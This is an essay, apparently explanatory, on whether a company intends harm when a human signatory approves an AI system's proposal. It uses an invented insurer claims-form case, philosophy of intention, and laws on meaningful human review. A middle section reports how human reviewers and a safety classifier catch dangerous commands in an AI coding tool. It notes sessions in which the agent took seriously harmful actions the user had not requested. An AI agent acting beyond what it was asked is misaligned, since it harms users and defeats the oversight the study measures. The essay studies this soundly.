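# When humans approve AI-generated decisions: does the organization intend the result?

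## What it means to approve a decision one did not plan

Under human approval of AI-generated decisions, an AI system works out what an organization should do, and a person with authority accepts or rejects the proposal. That person, the signatory, may have had no part in the planning. They may expect results they never asked for, and may welcome some and dislike others. If one of those results harms people, did the organization intend it? Philosophers of action, psychologists and lawyers have all worked on parts of this question, mostly with human planners in mind, such as civil servants who draft what ministers sign and consultants who recommend what boards adopt. When the planner is an AI system, people can also dispute whether anyone planned the result at all.

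This arrangement is spreading to important decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for more openness about which decisions AI developers leave to their own systems, notes that the AI developer Anthropic is considering requiring humans to review and approve certain decisions but has not yet said which. It also warns that a human's formal authorization may not guarantee that a human made the decision. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that a machine's output can acquire authority through the organization's rules, although the system does not hold authority the way a human office-holder does, and that responsibility stays with the people and organizations that set up, run and oversee the arrangement. This does not settle what those people and organizations intended.

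### The claims-form case

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to look for savings in claims handling. The system proposes that everyone who makes a certain type of claim fill in a second form. According to the accompanying forecast, the form will save 1 million a year by producing cleaner files. It will save another 4 million because 2,000 claimants a year will give up on money the insurer owes them. Running the form costs 2 million. Under the insurer's rules, the change becomes the company's decision only when the claims director approves it. The director did not ask for the form and would not have thought of it, but signs the approval.

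There are four versions of what happens at that desk:

- A: The director reads the forecast, including the line about the 2,000 claimants, and signs only to get cleaner files.
- B: The director reads the same forecast and signs for the savings.
- C: The director signs without reading.
- D: The form is already in use when the director approves it.

The form and the loss to the claimants are the same in every case. A and B differ only in the director's reason for signing. In C, the director lacks information that was readily available. D changes the date and could be combined with any of the others. In its simplest version, the director has read the forecast, some claimants have already given up, and more will if the form stays.

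Parts of this invented example have real counterparts. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 on a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. An algorithm flagged mismatches between diagnoses and the tests or treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for them, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each according to internal documents. This is probably about as close to variant C as a documented case will come. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. In their presentation, they forecast more than 17,800 extra denials a year and savings of roughly $2.4 million, and acknowledged "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Another company document included an estimate that only 5% of people would appeal such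 a denial.

The figures are consistent with people at Cigna wanting patients not to appeal, or with their only expecting it. The former executives' accounts also fit either reading. Alan Muney, who helped build the system, said that it picked out claims Cigna had a right to deny, for care the company considered unneeded or even harmful. Ron Howrigon, who had no part in building it, described the economics as a matter of denying everything and seeing what comes back on appeal. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. The Cigna case differs greatly from the invented one because it was often disputed whether Cigna owed the money, whereas the invented case stipulates that the 2,000 claimants are entitled to theirs.

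In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to demand the data behind insurers' AI tools, because an insurer's use of software that optimizes payouts may support a claim that it acted in bad faith.

### Intending, foreseeing and acting intentionally

To intend an outcome is to seek it as an end or as a means to an end. The director in B approves the decision for its savings, most of which are money that entitled claimants never collect, so B is the natural case for asking whether the director intends claimants to give up.

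To foresee an outcome is to expect it, whether or not one aims at it. The directors in A and B foresee that 2,000 people will give up, but the director in C does not. A side effect is an outcome that is neither the agent's end nor a means to it. The director in A would say that the 2,000 lost claims are a side effect, but that may be wrong, because cleaner files alone would not cover the cost of the form.

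The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the contrast with a standard pair of cases. A terror bomber kills civilians in order to break the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. The number of deaths may be the same and equally certain, but only the terror bomber needs the deaths for the plan to work. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The entry adds that the good aim must be weighty enough to justify the harm, and that the agent must try to keep the harm small. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not justify it by pointing out that the death was merely foreseen. Likewise, showing that the lost claims were a side effect would not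 be enough to clear the director in A.

Jeremy Bentham drew a similar line in the eighteenth century, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, using variants of one killing. William II of England died on a stag hunt from a wound that Sir Walter Tyrrel gave him. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, Bentham calls the death "obliquely" intentional. If he killed the king in order to rob the body, the death was directly intentional, as a means. For Bentham, a result is directly intentional when the prospect of it was one of the causes that moved the person to act. The robber resembles the director in B, and the man who shoots at the stag resembles the director in A, at least by that director's own account. The director in C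 doesn't quite match the Tyrrel who never thought of the king's death, because nobody had given Tyrrel a forecast.

Most later writers describe the effects Bentham calls obliquely intentional as foreseen but not intended. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) also separates the effects an agent intends from those the agent only expects. He treats intentions as elements of partial plans that people use to organize what they do over time and with others.

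The adverb "intentionally" is more ambiguous than the verb "intend". Some philosophers hold that one can do a thing intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives an example that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He neither intends nor wants the people inside to come to harm, but he poisons them intentionally. If that is right, the director in A may drive claimants away intentionally without intending that they give up. The *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 draft that has shaped the criminal law of most US states, defines "intentionally" more narrowly, as "purposely". So two people who agree on every fact about the director could still disagree about whether the director acted intentionally, because they mean different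 things by the word.

### Ratifying and endorsing

To ratify a decision is to formally approve something that someone or something else has worked out. In this broad sense, the director ratifies the form in all four variants. Lawyers usually reserve the word for approval after the act, which fits only variant D. The American Law Institute quotes a definition from its own restatement of US agency law, under which ratification means affirming another's prior act, so that the act counts as if an agent with actual authority had done it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, also requires the approver to make a conscious decision to approve, with full knowledge of the relevant events. A director who approves the form after the fact without reading it would have trouble meeting this requirement. Variant C is a pure example of rubber-stamping,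 which means approving a decision without examining its merits.

Legal effect can be retroactive, but it is much less clear that an intention can be. Bentham imagines that you mean to run into a man and knock him down, but somebody else does it of his own accord before you have taken a step. You wanted the man to fall, but his fall was not intentional on your part because the act was not yours. The director in D is in a similar position towards the claimants who gave up last month, but in a quite different one towards those who will give up next month because the director let the form stand.

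To endorse a motive, a reason or a decision is to take a stand in its favour rather than merely let it through. A director who signs a form only because it is late and the queue is long ratifies it without endorsing it, while one who also defends it before the board as good policy does both. Endorsement can also be partial. The director in A stands behind the cleaner files but prefers not to discuss the rest.

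People can ratify an AI proposal without endorsing it, or without quite knowing what they are endorsing, when they inherit the system's evaluative frame. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes people who can override a system, are expected to do so, and answer for the outcome, but never judge the frame the decision depends on. In the claims-form case, the frame is visible in the layout of the forecast, which lists the 4 million under savings. A director who compares 5 million in savings with 2 million in costs has already accepted counting unpaid debts to claimants as a gain, perhaps without considering whether to do so.

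### Three questions about one signature

Concluding that a company intended a result because its director knew about it and signed takes at least two steps, though people readily treat them as one. The first goes from what the director knew to what the director intended, and the second goes from the director to the company. Several people may also hold an intention together, so there are three questions: whether the director intended the result, whether a group intended it together, and whether the company intended it.

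Whether the director intends claimants to give up is a question about one person's ends and means. Cases A and B test it, since the two directors know the same things and sign the same document.

A shared intention consists of linked attitudes that make the conduct of several agents one joint action. The director might share an intention with the colleagues who will send out the form, the board that wants lower costs or, more controversially, the system that drew up the plan. But a claims director who wants cleaner files and a finance director who wants the savings may each do their part in introducing the form without jointly aiming at any one result.

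The insurer can intend the result only if organizations can have intentions of their own, distinct from those of their members, and whether they can is controversial. If they can, much depends on the insurer's decision procedure, the rules that determine what counts as its own decision.

Either the director or the company can intend a harm that the other does not. A director with a grudge against claimants might sign out of spite, on a form that the company wants only for its files. That director intends the harm, but it would be odd to attribute the spite to the company. The reverse may be true in A. The director does not aim to harm claimants, but the company has formally adopted a plan that pays for itself only if people give up, and some would say that this is enough for the company to have that aim.

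The gap between members and group also arises in cases without AI. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, by Storrs-Fox, discusses Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Many people made mistakes, and each person's share may have been small. Storrs-Fox, like many philosophers, holds that the state and the health service are themselves agents and can be culpable for the whole even if no individual is (groups that include AI agents raise extra problems). Someone who denies that groups are agents must either assign all the blame to the members or accept that nobody bears some of it.

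### Why it matters whether anyone intended the result

The 2,000 claimants lose the same money in every variant, but people usually respond more severely to a harm that someone intended than to one that someone foresaw or overlooked. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a 2026 review, intentional violations draw more blame than unintentional ones across cultures, even when the unintentional ones have severe consequences. People also blame others for harm they did not foresee but should have, so they may also blame the director in C. The pattern does not always hold, because outcomes matter too. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) find in *Mental states* that judgments of how wrong an act was depend largely on what the agent wanted and believed, while blame and punishment also depend on how badly things turned out.

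Apology follows a similar pattern. *Victim's Perspective of Forgiveness Seeking Behaviors After Transgressions* reports that victims of intentional offences are angrier, expect an apology more, and are less willing to forgive, so apologizing may not be enough. The insurer could write "We are sorry that our form was hard to complete" or "We are sorry that we counted on your giving up." Which apology is honest depends on the answer to the third question, because the company would be the one apologizing. Storrs-Fox points out that a representative commonly apologizes on the group's behalf, and that people may also demand fines or compensation from the group.

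In criminal law the differences can decide which offence a person has committed. The *Model Penal Code* has four grades of culpability. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk and were not. A director who signs unread might be reckless or negligent, depending on whether they ever considered what the forecast could contain.

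Ordinary people follow this ranking only in part. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) ran experiments in which more than 1,600 participants read short scenarios about people causing harm and rated how much punishment each deserved. Their earlier work had found that people generally punish purposeful harm most and negligent harm least. But participants gave knowing and reckless harm about the same punishment, even after clearer definitions had made them better at telling the two apart. If this carries over from individual wrongdoers to executives, people would punish a director who left the forecast unread because he suspected it contained something unpleasant about as much as one who read it in full.

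## What reviewers notice before they sign

Only a signatory who has some inkling of a harm can intend or foresee it. If most people who approve AI proposals are like the director in C, who signs without reading, organizations will often do harm that no signatory intended or foresaw, and the distinction between intending and foreseeing will matter less in practice than in theory.

Some of the most direct evidence on this comes from people who were approving much smaller things than an insurer's claims procedure.

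### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is a programming tool from Anthropic in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on the user's machine. Under manual review, the user approves or refuses at a permission prompt before the tool acts. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate automated check called a classifier examines each command and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the change, including one that measured how well humans review.

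The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous would run whatever the tester clicked. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when the tester had already answered 50 or more prompts.

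A refusal suggests that the tester noticed something. An approval is harder to interpret, because the tester might have understood the command and not cared. The code was not theirs, and they had no real project to lose. Such testers would resemble the director in A more than the director in C, and the study cannot distinguish the two, since it recorded only clicks. People may also take more care when they know they are being watched, which would push the figure the other way. The fall over the session is more informative, because the setting was as artificial at the first prompt as at the fiftieth. But fatigue may not fully explain the fall, because people who click quickly reach a fiftieth prompt sooner, so there may have been more of them among the late cases.

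Anthropic also sells the alternative, a classifier that blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a human had approved, while humans stopped only 6 that it had let through. These figures count only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and one would also want to know how often this one blocks harmless commands. The answer wouldn't change how few of the dangerous commands humans stopped.

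The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model graded the sessions. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned these users to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

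Suppose that the figures are roughly right. Replacing the human with the classifier then prevents a good deal of harm, but it gives nobody foresight of the harm that remains. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and in auto mode no human would have looked at those at all. An organization could sensibly prefer this arrangement. It could no longer claim that a person had considered each step. (Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.)

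Adding signatures helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer had the testers' 13.6% chance of objecting and looked independently, it would take five to make an objection slightly more likely than not. But co-signatories are seldom independent, because the third person to sign can see the first two signatures and may take them as a reason not to read.

### Approving a plan and approving its steps

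In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone proves little, since a user who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97% of them if 97% were fine. The experiment is better evidence that users click by reflex.

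Users approve nearly every command, but when the tool presents a plan of what it is going to do, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of this gap must come from what they are judging. A command is mostly either safe or unsafe, but a safe plan can still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for a better one. Still, users seem to make their decision when they review the plan, and to regard the commands as carrying it out.

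This is roughly what we would expect from Bratman's account of planning. A person who has settled on a partial plan fills in the means later and does not normally reconsider the whole plan at every step. People with limited time and attention could hardly do otherwise. But an AI agent fills in the means itself, and the person who adopted the plan may never find out what they were.

Some users decide once to trust the tool with a whole class of actions, and then make no decision about any particular action in that class. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

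The claims director receives the form as a single proposal with its costs and savings laid out. This is more like a plan than a command, so there is some reason to expect the director to give it more thought than the testers gave their prompts. But the loss to claimants is only one line in the plan. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people read every line, and the experiment did not test whether they would catch a dangerous step within a plan. A director might spend an hour arguing about the 2 million running cost and never reach the line about claimants giving up.

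How the proposal reaches the director matters too. If the board has already approved a programme to cut claims costs, the form may arrive as item 43 in a batch of process changes, and the director will probably treat it as a step in something others have decided. But the board has never heard of the form, so nobody in the company has decided anything about the 2,000 claimants, even though both the board and the director have signed.

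### When checking is the whole job

Permission prompts interrupt people who are trying to do something else, but the participants in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had nothing to do except check. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong and in what way. The first three were all correct for some groups and all wrong for others. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

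Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors where the suggestion garbled a number, for instance by confusing two digits, and about 77% where it gave a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In another table the suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% got it right.

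These people did far better on the easy errors than the testers in the Claude Code experiment, and the set-up explains much of the difference. More than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong, and for each one they were asked directly whether it was correct and could look at the table containing the answer. Someone approving proposals at work usually encounters fewer errors and is asked a vaguer question.

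The 31% matters most for the claims-form case. In the invented forecast, the damaging line is in plain words, but a real forecast might instead list "reduced claim volume", worth 4 million. The director could check that figure and find it correct. To see that the 4 million consists of unpaid debts, the director would have to ask why the volume falls and know what the policies promise. A director who doesn't make that connection has not foreseen the loss, even after reading every word of the proposal.

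Beck and colleagues take their explanation of such lapses from research on how people check survey data. Checkers try to save mental effort, use shortcuts, and go easy on a source they like or trust. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they may assume there is a reason for an odd-looking answer. The experiment tested the first three ideas.

In the test of effort, some participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type a value marked fewer suggestions wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. In a simple comparison it was slightly higher, 68% against 66%. The extra work changed which mistakes people made more than how many. If an organization lets reviewers sign with one click but requires a written justification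 to refuse, they will sign more bad proposals, even though they may be no less accurate overall.

Early experience of the system made no clear difference. Participants who had just seen three wrong suggestions did about as well on the rest as those who had seen three right ones. Half of the participants could earn a 75 pence bonus by finishing in the top tenth for accuracy, but they did no better than the others. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

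Attitudes to AI mattered more. Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. The sceptics among them were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Those who thought well of AI let more errors pass, which is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may go together with some other trait that makes people careful. But if the pattern holds for executives, a company that has its keenest AI users approve AI proposals will have signatories who foresee less of what will result.

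Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. The raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, although slower participants did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. Even so, a review must require some minimum time. ProPublica reported that an average Cigna denial took 1.2 seconds, about a fortieth of the time these participants took to check one number. That figure measures how fast the doctors worked, not how many errors they missed, but it is hard to see how anyone could weigh a patient's diagnosis against a test in that time.

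### What the law counts as a human decision

Legislators and courts have had to decide when a human's part in an automated decision is real, usually because somebody's rights depend on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The meaning of "solely" is important because a company could avoid the article by hiring someone to click if any human click were enough to exempt a decision.

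In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice addressed a related loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned someone down after receiving a score from the agency. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the agency appeared only to supply information and the lender formally made the final decision.

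The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares more specific rules from two US states, both starting on 1 January 2027. California's rules exempt a system if a human is properly involved, which means the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The director in C has the authority and perhaps the knowledge, but analyses nothing and so fails the test.

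Colorado has a lower threshold, so its law may apply even when a human contributes substantially to the decision. The legislature replaced an earlier AI law with SB 26-189 in May 2026, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains. The new law covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people in fields such as lending, hiring and insurance. According to Zweifel-Keegan, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

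The state adopted detailed rules on 19 November, which Staney (2026) quotes for recruiters in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation materially influenced the decision if the organization reviewed it before or during the process. The organization can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output. It can also show that this person had enough time, authority and expertise for such a review. Evidence that the organization has decided against the system's output helps too.

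In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the rebuttal fails.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to the earlier draft of 6 October, under which the presumption depended partly on whether the output was consistent with the final decision. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation and would penalize accuracy, because the presumption would apply to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the system. This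 is a fair point, since a good reviewer and a good system should agree most of the time. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the reviewer saw the output. This does not single out agreement, but it still leaves the organization with the burden of proof. There is a practical case for that, because outsiders cannot tell afterward whether a reviewer agreed independently or clicked by reflex, and the organization has the records.

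The presumption settles only whether the law covers the system, not whether anyone discriminated, let alone what anyone intended. It may also have no effect for some time, because the rules are not yet final and a court order has paused enforcement while the AI company xAI challenges the law.

Someone who receives an adverse decision in Colorado can also ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) explains that the reviewer must be trained for the task, have the power to override the decision, consider the relevant evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. According to Staney, the adopted rules bar AI from assisting in the review, which the organization must finish within 45 days. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the rules set out when a company may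 decline the request.

The Colorado General Assembly left out some uses of AI that only summarize, organize or present information for a human to review. This seems to underestimate how much a summary can influence the reviewer. A forecast that listed the claimants' unpaid money under "savings" could strongly sway a director's decision without scoring or recommending anything.

These laws mainly cover decisions about particular people, whereas the claims director is approving a procedure for everyone who makes a certain type of claim, so they may not apply to the form at all. They are still useful as attempts to define a real review, and they show that such a review is neither necessary nor sufficient for foreseeing a particular harm. A director with authority, training and enough time could study ten other documents and miss the line about the claimants. The director in B might read the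 forecast, like the savings and consult nothing else. That director would do badly on Colorado's list, although B is the case in which someone is most plainly aware of the loss. The legal tests measure how much of the deciding a human did, so a record of careful review is only indirect evidence that the human knew of a given result.

### Is an unread approval a decision at all?

An Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), raises a more basic doubt. A tax officer keyed some details into a computer system, which generated a letter to a taxpayer from a template. The letter appeared to say that a lump sum would settle the debt, including interest. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later insisted that interest was still due. A majority of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching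 a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no officer had concluded that the taxpayer need not pay the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that automated systems were already undermining the expectation that a human mental process lies behind each official decision.

The majority's view has the uncomfortable implication that the less thought officials give to what goes out in their name, the less their office has decided. In this case, the taxpayer bore the consequences.

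The same reasoning does not show that the insurer in C never decided to introduce the form. Unlike the tax officer, who did not mean to waive anything, the director in C means to approve whatever is in the file. That is a mental process, though a minimal one, and it ends in the conclusion that the proposal should go ahead. But the director never reaches any conclusion about the 2,000 claimants.

### The director who did not look

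In the pure form of C, then, the director who signs neither intends nor foresees the loss. The director intentionally signs and intentionally leaves the forecast unread, but signing a document does not amount to intending everything in it. People who accept a website's terms without reading them have agreed to those terms, and a court may hold them to the agreement. But if clause 30 lets the company sell their address, it would be strange to say that they were aiming at the sale.

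A better objection is that few real directors are as innocent as the one in C. A director who has worked in claims for twenty years knows that extra forms put people off. Without opening the file, they might well expect a few claimants to give up, though not that 2,000 will or that the savings depend on it. This director foresees a vaguer version of the result, and so is somewhat closer to A than the director in C is. A director who leaves the file closed because they suspect what it contains is closer still, and criminal courts sometimes treat that kind of deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

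The director is at fault for signing without reading the forecast, even if they didn't foresee the loss. Reading it was part of the job and would have taken a few minutes, and the forecast described the harm. A director who signs a form unread is just as careless if it happens to be harmless.

How serious a fault it was not to look depends on how much effort looking would have taken and what it would have achieved. A director with one short forecast to read has little excuse. But testers who had already answered 50 prompts caught about one dangerous command in twenty, so a director on the sixtieth approval of the day might have opened the file and missed the line anyway. More of the fault then lies with whoever decided that one person should sign sixty proposals a day.

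## Whether the signatory intends what they foresee

The directors in A and B expect the same loss, but one signs to get cleaner files and the other to get the savings. Whether their intentions also differ depends on what an intention is, and philosophers have given quite different accounts of that.

### When foresight is enough

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, would have said that both directors intend the same things. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he admits that people usually take the intention of an act to be the consequences the agent desired. But for exact discussion of morals or law, he thinks it best to include every consequence the agent foresaw as certain or probable. On this usage, both directors intend that claimants give up, and so would a director who signed with great regret.

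Sidgwick's reason is that people cannot escape responsibility for results they foresaw by saying they did not want them. Even if this is true, it may be a poor reason for the definition, because the director in A can be responsible for the loss without having intended it, just as a careless driver can be responsible for a crash.

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham also calls results intentional when the agent only foresaw them, but he draws finer distinctions among the results that moved the agent. A result is ultimately intentional if the prospect of it would have been motive enough on its own, and mediately intentional if it moved the agent only because it would lead to something else. The director in B bears the claimants no grudge and would be just as pleased to save the 4 million some other way, so their giving up is mediately intentional. Bentham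 also allows that several results can move an agent at once. A director who wanted both the cleaner files and the savings would intend both, and real directors probably often have such mixed motives.

Anscombe's *War and Murder* (1961) gives a counterexample to the view that foreseeing a result is enough to intend it. Someone goes to prison rather than do what the authorities demand, knowing they will lose their job. Knowing this doesn't make the loss intentional. Similarly, suppose the claims director refuses to sign, knowing that the company will lay off ten people to make up the money. If foresight were enough, the director would intend the layoffs by refusing, much as they would have intended the lost claims by signing.

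Anscombe also worried that if I am as answerable for what I foresee as for what I do, no act is absolutely forbidden. If an innocent person would die unless I did something wicked, refusing would make me a murderer, so all I could do is weigh one evil against the other. This would not have troubled Sidgwick, a utilitarian who thought weighing consequences was right anyway. But even someone who doesn't believe in absolute prohibitions may find it odd to say that the director who refuses intends the layoffs.

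### Asking the director why

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. A person can reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that". The director in C could say this about driving claimants away. Saying "For no particular reason" answers the question rather than rejecting it.

The same action has many descriptions, and the question "Why?" may apply to it under one description and not another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who struck someone intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with a single blow. Asking "Why?" repeatedly also puts the descriptions in order. For example, a man moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he pumps water because he is filling the tank of a house.

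In B, the director signs to introduce the form, introduces it to make claimants give up, and makes them give up to save money. In A, the director signs to introduce the form and introduces it to get cleaner files, which fully explains the decision without mentioning the claimants. If asked "Why are you making people give up?", the director in A could only reply that they know it will happen but aren't trying to make it happen.

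Anscombe considers a reply of this kind. The man at the pump, who knows the water is poisoned, says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If his reply is true, then by the criterion in *Intention* he does not poison the household intentionally, because the reply falls outside the range of answers that define intentional action. Some later philosophers disagree, and Anscombe herself goes on to ask whether people can determine what their intentions are just by saying what they are.

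In *War and Murder*, Anscombe argues that since the seventeenth century many people had thought of an intention as an inner act that one can produce at will. On that theory, one could make any deed lawful by "directing" one's intention, which in practice meant making a little speech to oneself about what one meant to be doing. One doctrine of the time allowed a servant to hold the ladder for his criminal master as long as he did so only to avoid dismissal. Anscombe considers such doctrines perverse. The servant may care only about his wages, but he earns them by helping his master climb, so he can hardly claim that the climbing is a side effect.

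So it counts for little what the director in A thinks while signing. Their conduct before and after is better evidence.

### What an intention does

If intentions are parts of plans, as Bratman holds, then we can recognize them by their role in a person's planning. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes three such roles, following the philosopher Frances Kamm's reading of Bratman. People who intend a result look for means to bring it about, try another way if one fails, and, if they are rational, rule out other intentions that would conflict with it.

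Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, contrasts what a marathon runner intends with what the runner only expects. Getting to the track by nine is just a means to running the race, but the runner intends it and will think about how to do it. The runner also expects the race to wear down their sneakers, but gives no thought to how to wear them down, and nothing would have gone wrong if the sneakers came through unworn.

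Suppose that after a year only 300 claimants have given up, instead of 2,000. The director in B has a problem and may ask for a longer form or a shorter deadline, while the director in A has no problem as long as the files are free of mistakes. Now suppose the customer service team offers to set up a helpline that would get nearly everyone through the form. The director in A can accept, perhaps with relief, but the director in B must either refuse or abandon the plan. The two will also monitor different things, since B's director will track how many people drop out and A's director will track how many files contain mistakes.

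On this account, the director in B intends claimants to give up and the director in A doesn't. But an intended means binds people only as long as they stick with the plan it belongs to. B's director wants to save money, so if claimants persist, the director might drop the form and renegotiate the office lease instead. Until then, B's director cannot be neutral about the helpline.

The two directors may also be hard to tell apart in practice, because they differ in what each would do if someone proposed a helpline. If nobody ever does, they could behave identically for years.

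A signatory can also come to intend a result after signing. Once the director in A has signed, the finance department may put the 4 million into next year's budget. When fewer people than expected give up, someone will ask the director where the money is. If the director then starts looking for ways to get more people to give up, they now intend what they only foresaw when they signed.

### Doing something intentionally without intending it

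Bratman uses a story about video games to argue against what he calls the Simple View, that people intend to do whatever they do intentionally.

A player plays two difficult games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to guide a missile into a target. The games are linked so that the player cannot hit both targets, and the player knows this. Hitting either one earns a reward, so it makes sense to try for both. The player hits target 1 through skill, in just the way they were trying to, and so hits it intentionally.

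On the Simple View, the player must have intended to hit target 1, and also target 2, since they were trying equally hard to hit both. But people use intentions to coordinate what they do, and it is irrational to have two intentions that one knows cannot both succeed. The player would therefore be irrational, yet their strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that the player hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it. They may have intended only to try to hit it, or to hit one of the two.

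The argument directly concerns only cases in which someone tries for incompatible things. But it shows that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, and Bratman thinks this also happens with some side effects. Suppose the marathon runner's sneakers are a family heirloom, and the runner notices during the race that they are wearing out. Bratman would then say that the runner wears them down intentionally, but without intending to.

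The same would then be true of the director in A, since 2,000 unpaid claims matter more than a pair of shoes. Bratman sees an advantage in separating the two words, because people's views about responsibility can then influence what they call intentional without distorting their account of what is in someone's mind. Survey respondents seem to use "intentional" somewhat like this, while criminal codes such as the *Model Penal Code* avoid the ambiguity by treating purpose and knowledge separately.

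Bratman leaves open exactly when an agent brings about a foreseen side effect intentionally. He raises the possibility that the agent must be aware of the effect and not indifferent to it. In the claims-form case, this would have the unwelcome result that a director who felt bad about the 2,000 claimants would be driving them away intentionally, while one who didn't care about them would not.

### Can one sign a plan without intending its means?

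The analysis so far has been fairly favorable to the director in A. But the form pays for itself only because people give up, and their giving up is a means in the proposal the director signed.

Anscombe calls it nonsense to pretend not to intend the means one takes to one's chosen end. A critic of the director could add that a signature covers the whole document. The company offered the director one plan to accept or reject, and the director did not cross out the line about the claimants.

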